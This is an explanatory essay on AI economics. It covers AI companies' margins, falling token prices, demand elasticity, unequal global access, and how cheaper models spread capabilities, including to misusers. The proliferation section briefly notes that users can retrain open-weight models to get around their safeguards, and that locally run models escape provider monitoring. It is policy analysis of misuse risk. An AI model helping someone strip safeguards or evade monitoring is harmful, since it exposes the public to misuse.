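People often take AI companies' losses as proof that they sell queries below cost. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The company's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*).

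A loss on that scale doesn't show whether prices cover the cost of running the models, because the company also pays for research, training, staff and free use of ChatGPT. A company that earns $10 billion from customers, spends $5 billion serving them and spends another $12 billion on training and salaries would lose $7 billion, even though its customers pay twice what it costs to serve them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the document US companies file before they sell shares to the public, provided better evidence. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Compute and infrastructure therefore cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. This spending covers more than answering customers' queries, so the chips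 that served customers must have cost less than these amounts.

This figure counts compute for research but leaves out other costs of making sales, so it is not a gross margin. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% before the public filing. Both figures suggest that, on average, Anthropic charges more for its models than it spends to serve them, though some products could still lose money. Neither figure covers margins in 2022 to 2024.

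Anthropic's headline loss is even less informative than OpenAI's. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which involved no cash. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had to revalue the notes because its stock rose in value. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

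### Token prices and GPU rents in 2026

Two indices track what customers actually pay. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, calculates the effective price of tokens that American firms buy from OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that this price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. Silicon Data's index covers a wider range of models and weights prices by use. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that by late October this index had fallen 54% from its May peak of $2.07.

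Unlike the AI Index figure, neither index holds quality fixed, so both fall when customers switch to weaker models, as many did. In Ramp's data, the share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's 68 cents is almost ten times the AI Index's seven cents, largely because firms buy much better models than Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

Caching can lower the effective price too. AI agents reread long conversations at every step, and providers charge much less for text already in the cache. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.50 for cached input. If a firm's cached share of input rose from 50% to 90%, its average input price would fall from $2.75 to $0.95, a 65% drop with no change in list prices.

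The cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose while token prices fell. Phillips (2026) concludes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that providing AI costs the industry more than it can charge, and that the gap is growing.

Trends in GPU rents and token prices alone can't establish whether the cost of running a model has fallen, because rents are charged per hour and tokens are priced per unit of output. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 4 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $0.50 to produce. If the rent rises to $2.50 but a smaller model and better software raise output to 10 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to $0.25. Companies that own their chips or rent them on long contracts also don't pay the current market rate. Demand for training can push rents up even if serving models is profitable.

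Rising rents probably reduced margins somewhat. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. But its revenue still comfortably exceeded its compute spending, so Phillips's conclusion doesn't fit Anthropic.

In March 2026, May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) that AI companies would go public and raise prices "because they have to". Prices instead fell over the following months. Habib could still be right once shareholders demand profits, and her argument applies most to models whose low prices depend on thin or negative margins. For GPT-3.5-level models, a price near the October 2024 level seems more likely to last, because rival hosts can undercut a provider that charges much more by offering open-weight models of that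 quality.

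## What the figure shows about diffusion, access and proliferation

Commentators cite falling AI prices to argue that AI will spread quickly through the economy, that poorer countries will be able to afford it, and that dangerous capabilities will reach more people. Lower prices give each argument some support, but each also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with price data.

### Whether cheaper queries lead to more use

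Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that if the price trend continues, "any AI capability that exists today will soon be available for very cheap". This implies rapid adoption only if price is what holds users back.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a small price cut raises use just enough to leave total spending unchanged. If buyers respond more strongly, spending rises. People in the AI industry often call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

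Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from usage on OpenRouter, where several companies host the same open-weight models and change their prices on different days. This let them compare each host's price with its daily traffic, and they found an elasticity just above one in size. That overstates the response of the whole market, because a customer who moves to a cheaper host adds to that host's traffic without using more AI. The researchers concluded that price cuts are unlikely to cause a market-wide Jevons effect in the short run. They call the estimates preliminary, partly because hosts may also change prices in response to demand.

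In a study of competition between open and closed models on OpenRouter, Lisk (2026) estimated an average price elasticity of −0.78 or −1.10, depending on the assumed size of potential demand outside the marketplace. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter traffic, also found weak price responses overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect among cheap models.

These estimates are close together, but they lead to quite different outcomes when the price falls very far. The table shows the outcome of each for a 286-fold fall, assuming the elasticity stays constant.

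| Elasticity | Rise in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.78 | 82-fold | 71% fall |
| −1.00 | 286-fold | none |
| −1.10 | about 500-fold | 76% rise |

The estimates come from modest price differences over short periods, and people may take years to build products around cheaper models, so none of these rows is a forecast.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's monthly tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. OpenRouter makes it easy to change suppliers, so the difficulty of switching probably isn't the main reason many customers passed up a much cheaper option. Benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or customers may care about privacy and support. However, OpenRouter handles just under 1%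 of the market and mostly serves software developers.

### What else holds adoption back

Adoption rose while prices fell. Stanford HAI reports that 78% of survey respondents said their organisations used AI in 2024, up from 55% in 2023. The share using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% to 71%. Models also improved and became far better known over the same period, so the survey can't isolate the effect of price. It also counts a firm that uses a chatbot for marketing copy the same way as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI.

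The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among others, argue that adoption depends more on reliability, skills and reorganisation than on price. Research on earlier technologies suggests the same. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes the "productivity J-curve" of Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first have to redesign work and train staff, so measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of these changes. If a firm would spend $200 on tokens and $50,000 on training and checking, free tokens would cut its total spending by 0.4%.

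Usage on OpenRouter fits this view. *State of AI* found that programming's share of tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Programmers can test a model's output by running it, and they already have tools that connect models to their work. Most other fields lack such tools. A later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, describes these complementary applications as "in their infancy, except for a few industries".

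Spending on programming didn't go mainly to the cheapest models either. Anthropic's Claude models took more than 60% of it for most of the period. About 40% of the customers who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a similar share of its June customers. Google's much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash never gained such a loyal group. *State of AI* suggests that customers stay with the first model that solves their problem. But GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, also kept many of its earliest users.

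The AI Index figure is most relevant to uses where an older level of ability is good enough, because price matters more there. Demirer and colleagues found that customers mostly used less capable models for translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile, the tokens customers bought came from a model scoring about 0.6 on a capability index, when the best available model scored above 0.7.

### How spending can rise while prices fall

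Businesses' spending on AI through APIs more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, according to an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Demirer and colleagues cite. The price of a given level of ability was falling quickly at the time.

The average price paid on OpenRouter barely moved during 2025. Input stayed near $1 per million tokens, while output fluctuated between about $2 and $4. Customers were buying better models instead of cutting their bills. The capability of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the same index.

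Suppose a firm buys 10 million tokens a month at $2 per million, for a monthly bill of $20. A year later, an equally good model costs $0.20 per million. The firm chooses a better model at $2 per million, finds more work for it and uses 50 million tokens a month. The price of the original quality level has fallen 90%, but the firm's monthly bill has risen to $100. This can happen even if buyers respond weakly to price, because better models also increase demand.

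Average prices did fall in 2026, as Ramp's data show, partly because some firms moved to weaker models.

### Who can use cheap models

An opinion article in The Manila Times (2025) argues that, as AI becomes cheaper to develop, poorer countries "could soon be able to access and leverage these technologies more affordably". It cites training costs of $100 million for GPT-4 and a fraction of that for DeepSeek's comparable model. The price of a query matters more to a school or clinic that only wants to use a model.

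At the AI Index prices, 1,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. For a school where 500 pupils each make ten such queries a day, 200 days a year, the yearly bill falls from $20,000 to $70. The lower bill is affordable for many schools that could never have paid the old one.

But use is unequal even when AI is free. ChatGPT has a free version, yet in May 2025 it received 50 times as many visits per internet user from high-income countries as from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page. The comparison covers only internet users, so people being offline doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap reflects the use of other AI services, but by measures that cover several services, less than 10% of working-age people use AI in most Sub-Saharan African countries.

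Middle-income countries are doing much better. They produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, which is less than those countries' share of the world's population. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts use at two in three people in some rich economies but close to 5% in many low-income countries.

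About a quarter of the Asia-Pacific region has no online access, according to Khabarsewa's *AI’s impact could worsen gaps between world’s rich and poor* (2025), a news report on the UNDP study. It also lists devices, digital payments, digital IDs and skills among the things people may lack. A developer with no way to pay online can't buy even seven cents' worth of tokens. The news report names Afghanistan, the Maldives and Myanmar as places short of resources such as skills and reliable power.

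Language affects both price and quality. Models split a sentence into more tokens in many languages than in English. If a language needs three times as many, the 1,000 queries cost 21 cents instead of 7. That is still cheap, so quality may be the bigger problem. MMLU's questions are in English, so a score of 75 doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B reaches GPT-3.5's level in Khmer or Hausa. *State of AI* reports that English accounted for 83% of OpenRouter's tokens, simplified Chinese for 5% and Thai for 1%, partly because OpenRouter's customers are largely developers.

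The low price is also for an older level of ability. In the same chapter as the 280-fold figure, Stanford HAI lists OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, at $60 per million output tokens, 400 times the $0.15 price of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The gap has since narrowed but remains wide. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at $20, 133 times Flash-8B's price. Someone who wants help with a letter may not notice the difference in ability, but a small law firm might if its rivals can afford the best model.

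### Why efficiency spreads capabilities

Some researchers worry about misuse for similar reasons. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that "bad-faith and good-faith actors alike" will be able to run more capable models as systems with fewer than 30 billion parameters improve and hardware becomes easier to get.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how capabilities spread. A developer's money buys computation, and training turns computation into performance:

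performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h gives the computation that an investment buys, and f_a gives the performance that this computation produces. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Both make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect.

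Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model with some new capability, and training then becomes ten times more efficient. A developer with $10 million can now match that model, while one with $100 million can train a model that would previously have cost $1 billion.

Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers that spend the most, and to spread later. For a while, governments have only a few companies to watch. Those companies can also use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biology, where attackers could keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

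### Why the price of a query is weak evidence of proliferation

Pilz and colleagues' model is about the cost of training, which doesn't always move with the price of a query. Stanford HAI estimates that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train and Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million. Low query prices partly reflect higher spending on training. The 280-fold fall doesn't show that more groups can build a model like GPT-3.5.

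Few people who want to misuse a model need to build one, however. They can use a hosted model or download an open-weight one, and which of these they use matters more than the price. A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers, block some of them or withdraw the model, but a developer can't take back weights it has released. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that users can retrain open-weight models to get around their safeguards. In the AI Index series, Llama 3.1 8B at ten cents therefore matters more for proliferation than Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at seven, because anyone who downloaded Llama in July 2024 can keep using it whatever happens to API prices.

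Even the 2022 price would have deterred few attackers, because a million tokens cost only $20. The fall in price matters more for harms that depend on volume. Writing 100,000 scam messages of 500 tokens each would have cost $1,000 at the first price in the series and $3.50 at the last.

The hardware needed to run a model is a more direct measure than price of how quickly capabilities spread beyond their developers' control. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% o1 had scored seven months earlier. Saving money is a poor reason to buy such a card, since $2,500 would pay for about 36 billion tokens at seven cents per million. The card would appeal to someone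 planning harm because no provider sees the queries run on it.

Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Larger open-weight models, which need more than one gaming card, are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also held for Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the private tests behind that argument may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions sometimes perform worse.

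### Dangerous capabilities and the time to adapt

Most analysts are not worried about GPT-3.5-level ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the examples of a model that could help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox. She quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for Deep Research, a much later product than GPT-3.5, as describing the company's models as only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

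Prices also fall at higher levels of ability, often faster. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold in two years, so a dangerous capability, once it exists, will probably become cheap too. But these price series track benchmark scores, and small models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are. A cheap model may match an expensive one on virology exam questions well before it can guide a novice through laboratory work.

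Toner distinguishes policies about the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most advanced at the time, from policies about a fixed capability, such as help with making a pathogen. Governments can keep watching frontier models because they take enormous computing clusters to train. The price trend matters for the second kind of policy. However expensive a fixed capability is at first, Toner writes, "it will rapidly become cheaper and more widely available".

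Toner therefore opposes the strategy of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She is open to each measure but doubts that governments could keep a fixed capability contained for long. She compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

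She instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. Governments and companies could use that time to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the harm that a given level of diffusion causes. They argue that controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

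The lag of open-weight models is a better guide to the length of the buffer than the rate at which API prices fall, because one release of open weights can end the buffer whatever the API price. Four to twelve months is not long to rework the security of a power grid. Toner supports limited delays to open releases, which would lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would let the work start sooner. She also accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.
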